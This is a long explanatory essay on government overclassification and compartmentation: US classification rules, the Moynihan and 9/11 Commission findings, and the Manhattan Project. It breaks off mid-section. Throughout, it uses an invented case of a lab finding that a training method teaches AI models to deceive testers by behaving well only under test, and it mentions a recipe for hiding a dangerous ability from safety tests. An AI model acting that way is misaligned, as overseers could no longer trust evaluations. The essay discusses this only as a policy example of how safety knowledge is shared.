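# Overclassification, Compartmentation and the Sharing of AI Safety Knowledge

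## What do overclassification and compartmentation mean?

Classification is a government's formal decision that disclosing certain information would damage national security; the law then limits who may see it. Governments often also divide their secrets into parts, so that a person cleared to see secrets sees only the parts their work requires. This is called compartmentation, or compartmentalization in the Manhattan Project. Overclassification means classifying information that does not meet the legal standard, or classifying information at a higher level or for longer than the standard warrants. Secrecy keeps knowledge from adversaries, but several official inquiries in the United States found that it had also kept vital knowledge from people on the government's own side.

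The same could happen to knowledge about the safety of artificial intelligence. Suppose a laboratory finds that one of its training methods teaches models to deceive their testers by behaving well during a test and differently afterwards. The laboratory would need to know whom it is allowed to tell. Other companies may be using the same method, and officials may be about to rely on the test results. A university group might show that the finding is mistaken, or that a small change to the method fixes the fault.

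| Who could use the finding | Unclassified | Classified | Classified and compartmented |
|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague without a clearance | Yes | No | No |
| A cleared colleague on another project | Yes | If their work requires it | Only once admitted to the compartment |
| An official about to buy the model | Yes | If cleared, and if the job requires it | Only once admitted to the compartment |
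| A rival company using the same method | Yes, if the laboratory chooses | Only cleared staff whose government work requires it | Only cleared staff admitted to the compartment |
| A university researcher who could check the result | Yes | Only if an agency sponsors a clearance | Only with a clearance and admission |
| An allied government's testers | Yes, export rules permitting | Only by an authorized route, such as the originating agency's consent | The same, with admission to the compartment |

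Unclassified information cannot always be shared freely. American agencies hold "controlled unclassified information", which the Reporters Committee's *Pentagon seeks extraordinary new power to evade transparency* describes as unclassified material that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits an agency to handle under safeguards. In 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress to let the defense secretary withhold such material from public-records requests, according to CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws* (2026). An agency that received the laboratory's finding could therefore withhold it without classifying it.

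### The AI terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, uses a narrower term, "covered frontier model", for a model whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold that officials set through a classified process (National Law Review, *Balancing Innovation and Risk*, 2026). In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) warned that developers without clearances may not learn what that threshold is.

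Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them can run, alter and study the model. They are stored as a file, usually a very large one, which a company can guard. A finding about a training method is harder to guard because one engineer can tell it to another in conversation.

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. In the invented case, alignment researchers would want to know why the training rewarded deception and what to change.

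Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. To identify what in the model distinguishes a test from ordinary use, they would usually need the weights as well as the written finding.

### How information becomes classified

Most American classification rests on presidential orders, which a president can replace by signing a new one. The most notable exception is nuclear weapons information, according to Lauren Harper in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (September 2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026) likewise says the executive branch mostly decides what is classified. The main order is Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which replaced a 1995 order with a single system for classifying, safeguarding and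 declassifying information. It still appears to be in force. The Congressional Research Service (2025) treated it as current in December 2025, and Harper linked to it as the governing order in September 2026.

The first decision to classify a piece of information is original classification. Only the President, the Vice President, designated agency heads and officials with written authority may make it, and four conditions have to hold:

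- an official with that authority makes the decision;
- the government owns or controls the information, or someone produced it by or for the government;
- the information falls into one of eight subject categories, among them military plans, intelligence sources, and scientific or technological matters relating to national security;
- the official determines that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

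The classification level depends on how much damage disclosure is expected to cause. Disclosing Confidential information could cause damage, Secret information serious damage, and Top Secret information exceptionally grave damage. An official with significant doubt about whether to classify information must leave it unclassified, and one unsure of the level must choose the lower one.

Even an alarming result that the laboratory reaches with its own money can be classified under the order only if the government has some control over it, through a contract or another legal route. If the laboratory has a defence contract and believes that its finding needs classification, it must protect the finding and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. The agency could place the result under the vulnerabilities of systems, one of the eight categories. It could also conclude that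 the result is basic scientific research not clearly related to national security, which Obama barred from classification. The order doesn't settle which description fits a discovery about how models learn to deceive, so the decision would depend heavily on one official's interpretation.

Once that official has classified information, anyone who paraphrases, restates or incorporates it in a new document must carry over the source's markings. This is called derivative classification, and it does not require the authority to make original decisions. Simply copying a document does not count. A writer who draws on several classified sources must apply the longest secrecy period among them. In 2017, the last year with government-wide counts, agencies reported 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones, or about 840 for each original one, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute.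 The ratio is only approximate, because the agency data were so poor that the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises the system from within the National Archives, stopped reporting the totals.

Much derivative classification follows a classification guide, a document that lists which elements of a subject staff must classify, at what level and for how long. A guide saves thousands of people from making each decision themselves, but it also covers results nobody has discovered yet. If an agency wrote an entry making "methods that cause models to mislead evaluators" Secret for ten years, every later result on that topic within its programs would be Secret from the start, even one that only showed developers how to avoid the fault. Agencies must review their guides periodically, but a guide stays in force between reviews.

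The official who classifies information also sets a date or event for its declassification, the formal removal of classified status, after which people may publish it. If the official cannot settle on an earlier date, the information stays classified for ten years, or up to 25 if its sensitivity requires it. Information about such matters as human sources and key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction can stay classified longer. Information that leaks to a newspaper remains classified for everyone who holds a clearance.

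### Who may see it

A clearance is the government's finding, after a background investigation, that a person is eligible to receive classified information. To receive it, the person must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know, meaning that the holder of the information must judge that this person requires it. Breaches can end a career, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2023) surveys the criminal laws that apply to unauthorized disclosure.

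Need-to-know is the requirement that most restricts outside scientists. Obama's order defined it by reference to "a lawful and authorized governmental function", and a professor checking someone else's result is not obviously performing one. Agencies must also establish that a person needs access before they begin the clearance procedure, so a researcher cannot get cleared first and then look for relevant work. A scientist who has never heard of the deception finding can hardly explain why she needs it, so someone who already has access must think of involving her. The order allows agencies to waive need-to-know for historians and certain former senior officials, but not for scientists who want to test a claim. Those scientists therefore depend on an agency choosing to set up a cleared channel, an arrangement in which outside experts receive clearances and review classified work.

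The order also includes provisions that limit secrecy. Agency heads must make classified information as accessible as possible to people who meet the three requirements, and in an emergency that threatens life they may disclose it to people who do not. Authorized holders who think a classification is improper are "encouraged and expected" to challenge it, with protection from retribution and a right of appeal to an interagency panel. Only people who already have access can use this procedure, so the rival company still using the faulty training method cannot use it to contest the secrecy of a document it does not know exists.

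Some classified information gets stricter protection than its classification level requires. A Special Access Program adds safeguards and access rules for a specific class of classified information. Unless the President authorizes otherwise, only a handful of senior officials may create one, and they must find that the threat is exceptional and the normal rules are insufficient, unless a statute requires the program. The number of people with access is supposed to stay reasonably small. Sensitive Compartmented Information is information about, or derived from, intelligence sources, methods or analysis, which agencies handle within formal control systems under the Director of National Intelligence. Neither is a fourth classification level above Top Secret, and a person with a Top Secret clearance can lack access to both.

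Restricted Data works differently. It covers information about the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of the special nuclear material that goes into them, and the use of that material to produce energy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes such information secret from the moment it exists, so it is often called "born secret". No official has to identify any damage from its release, and it has no ten-year limit; it stays secret until the government acts to release it. The government has also interpreted the Act as covering such information when private people work it out for themselves. Obama left this regime alone, so it still operates alongside the system in which information becomes secret only when an official decides to classify it.

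### Two different faults

Under the legal standard, information is overclassified if it is classified without proper grounds, at too high a level or for too long. If an agency classified the deception finding because it embarrassed a contractor, the classification would be improper from the start, because the order forbids classifying information to conceal error, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. If disclosure would do only some damage but the agency marked the finding Top Secret, the level would be too high. If the agency kept it secret after every developer had abandoned the method and disclosure could no longer do harm, the classification would have lasted too long. Congress thought the problem serious enough to pass the Reducing Over-Classification Act, which President Obama signed in October 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information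 Policy and Executive Order 13526*.

Compartmentation restricts who receives information, and it can be entirely lawful. Suppose the finding comes with a working recipe for making a model pass any safety test while hiding a dangerous ability. An official could classify the recipe correctly, at the right level and for the right length of time, and then confine it to twelve people, which would be compartmentation without overclassification. An agency could also overclassify with hardly any compartmentation, by stamping Secret on a summary of published papers about deceptive models and circulating it to every cleared employee whose work touches on AI. The difference matters for reform because officials who applied the legal standard perfectly could still divide their secrets so finely that nobody could put them together.

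### Company secrets and unpublished results

Most of what the public does not know about frontier AI is unclassified information that companies keep as trade secrets. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because competitors lack it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The owner can decide at any time to publish it, warn a rival, or practise controlled sharing, which means passing sensitive but unclassified findings to a chosen group under agreed terms. Once an agency classifies a finding, the company can no longer make that decision.

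A researcher's own decision not to publish is the weakest of the three kinds of secrecy. Someone who worries that a paper on deceptive models would serve as a manual may leave out the method or drop the paper. Unless a contract forbids publication, nothing legally enforces that restraint, and it doesn't bind anyone else who reaches the same result. All three kinds of secrecy can cover the same finding, and they look alike from outside, but evidence that one did harm is not automatically evidence against the others.

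### Four ways to lose knowledge

Compartmentation can keep knowledge from people who need it, even when everyone follows the rules. One team in the laboratory discovers the deception, while another team, in a different compartment, designs the safety tests and keeps using one that the models have learned to recognize. The first team would gladly warn the second, but it does not know which tests the second team is running, so it cannot tell that the warning is needed.

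Knowledge can also fail to pass from specialists to decision-makers. Researchers may know that an effect is strong in small models and that nobody has looked for it in large ones. The official who decides on deployment gets a one-page summary without that caveat, and cannot ask an uncleared expert whether the summary leaves anything out. This happens in open organizations too, but secrecy makes it worse because fewer people can notice the omission and object.

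A third loss occurs when knowledge does not pass from the secret program to outside researchers, and it harms both. Outsiders keep building with a method that insiders know is faulty. The program loses outside challenge, meaning criticism of a claim by competent people who did not produce it and do not depend on those who did. If the deception finding is an artefact of one badly designed experiment, the people most likely to point this out cannot do so because they have never seen the finding.

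The last loss is to later workers. The team's members move to other jobs, and the records stay in a compartment that few people remember. A new team finds the same behaviour in a new model and either starts from nothing or asks for the old files and waits for a review. Many generations of frontier models would pass during the default ten years of classification, so the finding could be released in full but describe systems that nobody runs any more.

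## What did the Moynihan and 9/11 Commissions find?

Congress created two commissions whose reports bear on how secrecy affected what the American government itself knew. The Moynihan Commission studied the secrecy system as a whole and reported in March 1997. The 9/11 Commission investigated the al-Qaeda attacks of 11 September 2001 and reported in July 2004. Moynihan's staff worked mainly from rules, statistics and samples of documents, while the 9/11 staff could trace particular facts from office to office and see where officials stopped passing them on.

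### Secrecy as a form of regulation

According to *Managing Secrecy* (Relyea, 1998), Congress asked the Moynihan Commission in 1994 to find ways to classify less information, so that legitimate secrets would be better protected, and to review how the government grants clearances. The commission's twelve members included Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a Democratic senator who became chairman, the conservative senator Jesse Helms, and John Deutch, the Director of Central Intelligence. The commission unanimously approved all 16 of its recommendations.

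In *Chairman's Foreword*, Moynihan called secrecy the "ultimate mode" of regulation. The government publishes ordinary regulations because they tell citizens how they must behave, and since 1946 citizens have been able to contest them under a general statute on administrative procedure. Secrecy limits what citizens may know, and nobody tells them what is being withheld. About two million officials and one million contractors could mark information as classified, and almost no one outside the agencies checked what they did.

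The Moynihan Commission found very little outside review of classification. Its *Rethinking Classification* described congressional oversight of classification practice as virtually nonexistent. A board of 35 agencies made security policy by consensus, so its policies often went no further than the least supportive agency would accept. President Clinton had created a seven-member council to bring in outside advice, but a year and a half later all its seats were empty.

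Surveys put the cost of protecting classified information at over $5.6 billion in 1995, excluding the CIA, which did not release its figures. Industry spent about half of that total. The commissioners also identified costs that the surveys missed. Once an official classifies a document, the government has to investigate everyone who needs to read it, prepare edited versions for wider use, and review it again before release. Under the rules, officials considered only the damage that disclosure might do, so they did not weigh any of these costs when deciding whether to classify a document.

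Moynihan argued that scientific knowledge advances because researchers publish claims and others challenge them. He cited the only earlier statutory inquiry into government secrecy, which warned in 1957 that overclassification slowed scientific progress and caused the country to lose its technical lead. A Defense Science Board task force under the physicist Frederick Seitz went further in 1970 and concluded that classifying technical information could easily do more harm than good by stifling critical discussion.

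The commission's fullest example was the official American estimates of the Soviet economy, discussed in *After the Fall*, part of the historical appendix to its report. In 1958 the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, said that the Soviet economy was growing at six to seven percent a year, a rate at which it would have overtaken the American economy in 1992 or even 1983. In 1990 the intelligence agencies still put Soviet output at 52 percent of American output, while the chairman of the president's Council of Economic Advisers thought it was about a third, a difference of some $900 billion. The appendix blames secrecy in part, because the agencies kept the statistical basis of the early estimates from outside economists who might have criticized it. But it also warns against "overblaming" secrecy. The CIA had published its estimates of Soviet output as early as 1959, and academic specialists working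 from much the same data and assumptions made much the same mistake.

Moynihan also thought that secrecy led officials to undervalue public information. In 1960 the pollster Lloyd Free surveyed a thousand Cubans and found overwhelming support for Fidel Castro. Government agencies received the results, but the following year the United States backed the Bay of Pigs invasion, which depended on an uprising against Castro. Moynihan suspected that officials would have given the survey more weight if it had been classified. That is a guess about their motives, but the planners did not need a secret source to learn of Free's findings.

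### Fewer secrets, better protected

The Moynihan Commission mainly argued that the government would protect its most important secrets better if it had fewer of them. Guards, investigators and reviewers are limited, and spreading them over millions of documents leaves fewer for the few that matter. Staff who see "Secret" on trivial papers also stop taking the label seriously. The *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* added that officials of unquestioned loyalty now routinely leaked classified material to win policy disputes.

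The reasoning is plausible, but the commissioners did not test it. In their best example, agencies had since 1995 moved about 95 percent of one major type of satellite imagery from a restricted compartment down to ordinary Secret. The change got the pictures to many more military users, few of whom held higher clearances, but it does not show that agencies guarded the remaining five percent any better. The commission's vice chairman, the Republican congressman Larry Combest, was more doubtful about the premise. In his *Vice Chairman's Foreword*, he called the goals of protecting and reducing secrecy "divergent at best" and said that in some respects they conflicted.

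### Whether anyone told Truman about Venona

Moynihan's most famous example was Venona, the Army project that decoded Soviet intelligence messages. In December 1946 the codebreakers read their first message, which concerned Soviet espionage against the atomic bomb project. Later messages exposed agents inside the American government. From 1948 the Army passed its results to the FBI, but neither told the CIA until 1952, apparently because the messages showed that Communists had infiltrated the CIA's wartime predecessor. The Soviet Union learned of the project several years before the CIA did. William Weisband, an Army cipher clerk, revealed it to the Soviets in 1948, and from 1949 the Soviet spy Kim Philby received summaries as a British liaison officer in Washington.

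Moynihan wrote that President Truman did not know either. Truman publicly dismissed the spying charges against officials such as Alger Hiss and Harry Dexter White, whose cover names both appear in the messages. Whether Truman knew is less settled than the story usually suggests. Moynihan later relied on an FBI memorandum of October 1949, which reported a dispute over whether to tell the president. General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, sided with the officer who wanted to restrict the material and said he would inform the president himself if the contents demanded it. The memorandum does not record whether he did.

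In *Did Truman Know about Venona?* (2000), published by the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, the agency's deputy historian, Michael Warner, examined a document suggesting that Truman might have been told. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists had found that in October 1950 the FBI sent the White House a "carefully paraphrased" identification of White as a spy, based on Venona. It went to Sidney Souers, Truman's top intelligence adviser. Warner could find no copy in the Truman Library and no sign that Souers passed it on. Souers and Truman met on 4 November, three days after gunmen had attacked the house where Truman was living and while Chinese troops were appearing in Korea. Warner concluded that Truman probably never heard about the identification, but allowed that he may have heard and paid no attention. Truman had ignored earlier allegations about White,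 which the FBI had been sending him since 1945.

Venona information therefore seems to have reached the White House, but probably not the president. A few officers decided who needed to know. A president needs no clearance, so no rule could have kept the information from him, but he could not overrule a decision he had not heard about. Moynihan compared the result to a poor market, in which agencies keep their secrets until someone offers one in exchange.

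### What Congress did with the recommendations

The Moynihan Commission wanted a statute to govern classification, because agencies could wait out a presidential order they disliked. Under the statute, officials would have to weigh the public benefit of disclosure against the need for protection, and information would stay secret for no more than ten years unless the agency certified a continuing need. The commission also asked for a single independent oversight office, a national declassification center, and one set of security standards for special access programs, and it wanted officials to give written reasons when they classified information.

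Moynihan and Helms introduced the Government Secrecy Act in the Senate in May 1997, and Combest and Lee Hamilton introduced it in the House. Both party leaders in the Senate became cosponsors in March 1998. That June, a committee approved a stronger version that let officials classify information only when the expected harm outweighed the public interest in disclosure, and barred courts from reviewing classification decisions. Relyea set out the objections that "national security" remained a vague standard and that, some would argue, the Constitution leaves such matters to the president. The bill was waiting for a Senate vote when he wrote in July 1998. The Senate never voted on it or on the version that Moynihan introduced in the next Congress.

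Several of the ideas took effect without the statute. Obama's 2009 order set up a National Declassification Center and required derivative classifiers to identify themselves and undergo training. The duty to weigh public benefit when classifying information, which would have changed decisions most, did not become a general rule.

### Why officials classify too much

An official who releases something harmful may lose a clearance or a job or, in serious cases, go to prison, but one who classifies something harmless usually suffers nothing. Needless classification harms other people, who may never learn that the information existed. A cautious employee who is unsure about a document will therefore classify it, whatever the rules advise.

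Moynihan noted that these penalties fall unevenly. Senior officials leaked freely, and he wrote that disclosure carried effectively no sanctions. He called avoiding paper altogether a privilege of the privileged, while for the "grunts" the rule was "stamp, stamp, stamp". Fear of punishment therefore explains the behaviour of junior staff better than that of their superiors, who have other reasons to like secrecy, including the power that comes from controlling information.

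Much overclassification also required no motive. Ninety-four percent of classification actions in the early 1990s were derivative, and the Moynihan Commission found that most of the people doing this work had little or no formal training. Some did not realize that they were classifying anything. One intelligence agency stamped Confidential on a memo inviting employees' families to visit, because the man who signed it was under cover. Leaving out his name would have made it unclassified. When the commission's staff asked why certain briefing slides were secret, one answer was, "This is just the way we prepare our materials." Some officials admitted to classifying information improperly because they did not trust other agencies to handle unclassified material with care.

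Obama's order also allows sanctions against officials who knowingly, willfully or negligently classify information improperly, but known uses are rare. In 2011 J. William Leonard, who had run the Information Security Oversight Office until 2008, filed a complaint over a document that prosecutors had used against Thomas Drake, a National Security Agency official. Leonard considered its classification indefensible. His successor declined to penalize anyone.

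### How much is overclassified

The published estimates range from 1 to 90 percent. The Moynihan Commission collected the first four in the table, and the last two come from 2004, when the 9/11 inquiry had revived interest in the subject.

| Who made the estimate | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Staff of two House subcommittees, 1985 | About nine-tenths would no longer qualify | A preliminary study, applying a narrower system that the staff proposed |
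| Information Security Oversight Office, for over a decade to 1997 | 1 to 10 percent of documents | The supervising office's own estimate |
| Defense Department's inspector general, 1995 | No figure; the process was "fundamentally sound" | An internal white paper |
| Rodney McDaniel, former executive secretary of the National Security Council | Only a tenth of classification was legitimate | Personal judgement |
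| Carol Haave, senior Pentagon security official, 2004 | Perhaps half | Judgement, given in testimony to a House subcommittee |
| Thomas Kean, chairman of the 9/11 Commission, 2004 | Three-quarters of what he had read | Personal experience |

Most of these figures are expert judgements, and the experts were answering different questions. The House staff asked how much would remain secret under stricter rules, so their figure does not measure breaches of the existing ones. Kean had read documents about terrorism that his inquiry requested, many of them several years old. Senator John Kerry similarly thought that, of the thousands of documents his committee reviewed on soldiers missing from the Vietnam War, no more than a couple of hundred pages still had any importance as secrets, though the documents' age alone could explain much of that.

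Audits of actual documents have found less overclassification. The Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010 required inspectors general to examine their agencies' practice. The Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2013 finding several improperly classified documents and widespread ignorance of the rules, but no sign of widespread misclassification. An auditor who asks whether a document fits an existing classification guide will find fewer errors than a reader who asks whether its release would harm anyone. The Moynihan Commission thought that attempts to put a precise figure on overclassification might be futile, and the disagreement remains unresolved.

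Even the count of classified material is uncertain. Moynihan asked whether there could have been some 400,000 new secrets in 1995 whose disclosure would cause "exceptionally grave damage". That figure overstated the number of new secrets, because only 21,871 of those Top Secret designations were original decisions. The rest were derivative, and many of them repeated old secrets in new documents. Agencies also extrapolated their totals from samples, and one classification action could cover a single page or several hundred.

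*Summer 1997 Update* (1997), in Issues in Science and Technology, reported that new classification actions had fallen to an all-time low of about 3 million a year by 1997. Agencies counted 49 million derivative decisions in 2017, about sixteen times as many, but by then they had begun to include e-mail and other electronic records. Without a later total, reformers in 2026 cannot use official figures to show whether overclassification is growing or shrinking.

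The complaints have continued. In January 2022 Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, told two senators that deficiencies in the classification system undermined national security. A bipartisan group of senators introduced two reform bills in 2023. One would have charged agencies according to how many classified records they produced, giving them a financial reason to classify less. Neither bill appears to have replaced Obama's order, and the Pentagon's 2026 request to Congress pointed towards withholding more information.

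### What the agencies knew about two hijackers

The 9/11 Commission's clearest evidence concerned Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, two Saudi members of al-Qaeda who helped hijack the aircraft that struck the Pentagon. *The 9/11 Commission Report* (2004) lists ten missed opportunities to disrupt the plot, the first seven of which concerned these two men.

In late 1999 the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, learned that men called Khalid, Nawaf and Salem were planning to travel to Malaysia. Its database contained enough information to suggest that Nawaf's surname was al-Hazmi, but nobody searched it, because the agency saw its job as answering requests from others and no one had asked. With the full name, the State Department could have found that al-Hazmi already had a US visa.

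The CIA discovered al-Mihdhar's full name in early January 2000 and, while he was on his way to the meeting, obtained a copy of his passport, which contained an American visa. An FBI agent on loan to the CIA's Bin Ladin unit drafted a message to tell the bureau, but a CIA desk officer told him not to send it. Hours later the same officer wrote in an internal cable that the FBI had received the visa documents. She could not later say who had told her this, and the commission found nobody who claimed to have passed the documents on. CIA officers who read her cable had good reason to think the matter was closed.

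In March 2000 the CIA learned that al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles on 15 January. Al-Mihdhar had been on the same flight, but the agency did not yet know that. No one told the FBI, and no one put either man on the State Department's watchlist. The CIA's inspector general later found that 50 to 60 people had read at least one of the agency's cables about the pair's travel in those months. All had the necessary clearances, and no secrecy rule prevented them from nominating a name for the watchlist.

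That October, al-Qaeda bombed the American destroyer *Cole* in Yemen, killing 17 sailors. FBI investigators identified a man called Khallad as one of the planners. In January 2001 an informant picked out Khallad in a surveillance photograph from the Malaysian meeting, which connected al-Mihdhar to a man suspected of planning the bombing. The CIA's leaders later testified that the FBI had known of this identification from the start, because the two agencies shared the informant. The commission concluded from the records that the FBI had not known.

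A CIA official working at FBI headquarters reread the old cables in May 2001 and saw both the visa and the flight to Los Angeles. He did not alert the bureau. Instead he asked an FBI analyst on loan to the CIA to go through the material in her free time, and she began in late July.

Legal restrictions mattered more at a meeting in New York on 11 June 2001. An FBI analyst showed the *Cole* investigators three photographs from Malaysia but would not explain why they mattered. Her knowledge came partly from National Security Agency reports, which were marked as off limits to criminal investigators without permission. She withheld the reports because the *Cole* investigation was a criminal case. A CIA analyst in the room knew about al-Mihdhar's visa but did not think he was authorized to answer the FBI's questions about CIA information. The FBI analyst assumed that he would speak up if he knew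 anything useful. Al-Mihdhar, who had left the United States the year before, returned on 4 July with a new visa.

The analyst reviewing the cables put the facts together on 21 and 22 August. Both men went on the watchlist on 24 August, but that list did not control who could board domestic flights. FBI headquarters sent the search for al-Mihdhar to New York as a routine intelligence matter, which allowed 30 days. The New York office gave it to an agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. An experienced *Cole* investigator asked to join the search, but headquarters refused, citing what officials called "the wall" between intelligence and criminal work, and he replied by e-mail that "someday someone will die".

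He was also right about the rules. The wall grew out of 1995 procedures for how FBI intelligence staff shared information with criminal prosecutors, and officials came to treat them as a much broader ban. The search for al-Mihdhar could have gone ahead under the existing *Cole* case, and the National Security Agency had already approved passing its information to the criminal investigators. The commission concluded that everyone involved was confused about what they could share.

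### How far classification was to blame

The commissioners concluded from this and other evidence that security requirements "nurture overclassification and excessive compartmentation of information among agencies". Staff risked criminal, civil or administrative penalties for sharing too much, but no penalties for sharing too little. The commission wanted to replace the need-to-know culture with a "need-to-share" one, in which agencies would write reports at the least restrictive level possible and keep sensitive details about sources separate. The Center for American Progress' *911 commission puts spotlight on secrecy* quotes the commissioners' objection to agencies "feeling they own the information they gathered at taxpayer expense".

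The hijackers' case supports only part of that finding. No one missed a fact because an official had overclassified a document. The people involved were cleared, and several sat in the same rooms. Inattention explains most of what went wrong in early 2000, and a false report that the FBI already knew made it worse. The obstacles on 11 June and in late August were a handling restriction and a misread legal procedure, and someone could have overcome both by asking the right office.

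Secrecy did play a part. When people are punished for sharing too much but not for sharing too little, they tend to misread complicated rules as forbidding sharing, and the FBI analyst who withheld the reports in June was responding to those incentives. Compartmentation also meant that nobody could see all the information and notice what was missing. The *Cole* investigators, for example, did not know that the CIA had a visa record they could ask for. Still, classifying half as many documents in 2000 would probably not have prevented the failure, because none of the crucial transfers of information depended on how many documents were classified.

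The commissioners thought that a more urgent search might have found the two men, who were living in the United States under their own names, and that detaining them could have derailed the plot. They did not claim that better sharing would certainly have prevented the attacks.

### Need-to-share and the leaks that followed

Congress adopted much of what the commission recommended in the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of December 2004. The act created a Director of National Intelligence, gave a statutory basis to a national centre where analysts from different agencies work together on terrorism, and ordered the president to build an "information sharing environment". Agencies opened databases to one another. In 2009 the Director gave the intelligence agencies a "responsibility to provide" information to authorized colleagues.

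The attempted bombing of an airliner over Detroit on Christmas Day 2009 showed the limits of giving analysts more access to information. The father of the bomber, a Nigerian passenger named Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, had already warned an American embassy about him. Analysts in more than one agency could have retrieved both that warning and intelligence about a plot in Yemen, but increased sharing had given them more material without more time to read it. The White House review found that the government had enough information to disrupt the attack, and that the main fault was analysts' failure to connect it.

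Wider access also exposed more information to theft. After 2001 the State Department made its diplomatic cables available on a Pentagon network for Secret information. Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied about 250,000 of them and hundreds of thousands of military reports, which WikiLeaks began to publish in 2010. The department cut the connection to the network, and in 2011 Obama ordered agencies to monitor insiders more closely. In 2023 Top Secret documents about the war in Ukraine appeared on the chat service Discord. Jack Teixeira, a young computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, had posted them. Air Force investigators found that supervisors had caught him looking at intelligence unrelated to his job and had not reported him properly. They also found that his unit had given technicians intelligence briefings to help them understand the value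 of their work, which had made it less clear what they needed to know.

These cases do not prove that the 9/11 Commission was wrong. Manning and Teixeira could browse material that their work did not require, and their supervisors overlooked warning signs. The commission had recommended a network that would control access to each piece of data rather than open everything to anyone who could log in. Agencies widened access faster than they built those controls. Any plots that shared intelligence helped to stop are largely secret, so outsiders cannot weigh the gains from sharing against the leaks. The record does count against the simpler claim that sharing information with more people always improves security.

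### What carries over to technical safety knowledge

Neither commission studied technical safety research, which differs from the hijackers' case. A visa record is useful as soon as it reaches someone who can act on it, but a recipient of the invented laboratory's finding about deceptive models would have to test it before relying on it. Sending the finding to one more cleared office would not be enough if nobody there could repeat the experiment. The disputed estimates of the Soviet economy are a closer comparison because they lacked expert criticism, but they are weaker evidence about secrecy because open research went wrong too.

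The incentives carry over more directly. An official holding a doubtful safety result would face the same one-sided risk as the FBI analyst in New York. The official would probably know even less than she did about who could use the result, because she had the investigators in front of her.

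## What happened when Oak Ridge was not told about the risk of a chain reaction?

The Manhattan Project, the American wartime program to build the atomic bomb, is a closer comparison because compartmentalization there held back a technical safety fact. It is also the model for recent proposals for a "Manhattan Project for AI". Chemists at a uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were preparing to handle enriched uranium without knowing that too much of it in one place could start a chain reaction. Physicists at Los Alamos, New Mexico, knew this, but the Army did not want them to tell the plant.

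### Groves's rule and the Los Alamos exception

Secrecy about uranium began in 1939 with physicists who had fled Europe and feared that Germany would build a bomb first. They sought an informal agreement among colleagues to keep sensitive results to themselves, as *Security Classification of Information* recounts. A government research committee took over the uranium work in June 1940 and adopted strict compartmentalization, following Army and Navy practice. General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who took charge of the project in September 1942, extended compartmentalization to whole factories and towns.

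In his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told* (1962), Groves wrote that people should know everything they needed for their own job and nothing else. A spy or a careless talker could then give away only a fragment. Groves also thought the rule made people work faster, because they kept to their own task. But he worried even about fragments, and Isegoria's *Piecing together of bits of published information is a prime source* (2025) reproduces a passage from the memoir in which he explained that intelligence services learn a great deal by combining small published facts.

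Oak Ridge separated uranium, Hanford in Washington State produced plutonium, and Los Alamos designed the bomb. No one could travel between sites without Groves's permission, according to the Nuclear Museum, and workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors. Bill Wilcox, a young chemist at Oak Ridge's Y-12 plant, recalled in the Nuclear Museum's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.’s Interview (2006)* that he had to call uranium "Tuballoy" under threat of imprisonment.

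*Manhattan District History, Project Y, The Los Alamos Project* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), the official history of Los Alamos, describes narrow limits on contact between sites. Under a June 1943 agreement, named representatives of Los Alamos and the Chicago laboratory could exchange findings on chemistry, metallurgy and some nuclear properties, but nothing about the design of weapons or production reactors. Only three people at Los Alamos could receive estimates of when large amounts of uranium and plutonium would be ready. The Los Alamos governing board asked for a permanent representative at Oak Ridge. In November 1943 it obtained permission for the director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, to visit.

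Inside Los Alamos, by contrast, scientists could talk freely with one another. Many of those Oppenheimer wanted to recruit had worked on other military projects and strongly opposed compartmentalization. Hawkins and colleagues describe a compromise in which the Army allowed this freedom in return for isolating the scientists from everyone else, on a remote mesa behind two fences. Oppenheimer also took responsibility for security policy inside the laboratory so that the Army would not control what scientists told one another.

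The clearest sign of this freedom was a weekly colloquium, open to staff with a scientific degree or equivalent training. Anyone who attended regularly could learn nearly everything about the laboratory's problems and progress, though speakers sometimes left out exact quantities. The colloquium's main purpose was to give the staff a sense of common effort. The official historians conceded that it was the hardest of the laboratory's meetings to justify on technical grounds and the greatest risk to security.

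*Los Alamos From Below*, a 1975 lecture by the physicist Richard Feynman, describes a group of young Army recruits who ran punched-card machines for the bomb calculations. Nobody had told them what the numbers meant, and they had completed three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to explain the work, they completed nine problems in three months. Feynman credited the explanation, but it probably accounts for only part of the gain, because he had also just replaced a supervisor who had lost interest in supervising, and the group learned to run several problems through the machines at once.

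### How a chain reaction starts, and why water matters

Natural uranium is mostly uranium-238. Only about 0.7 percent is uranium-235, which Oak Ridge was separating for the bomb. When a uranium-235 nucleus splits, it releases between two and three neutrons on average, and each may split another nucleus. In a small lump, most neutrons escape through the surface before splitting another nucleus. A larger lump has less surface for its volume, so a smaller share escapes.

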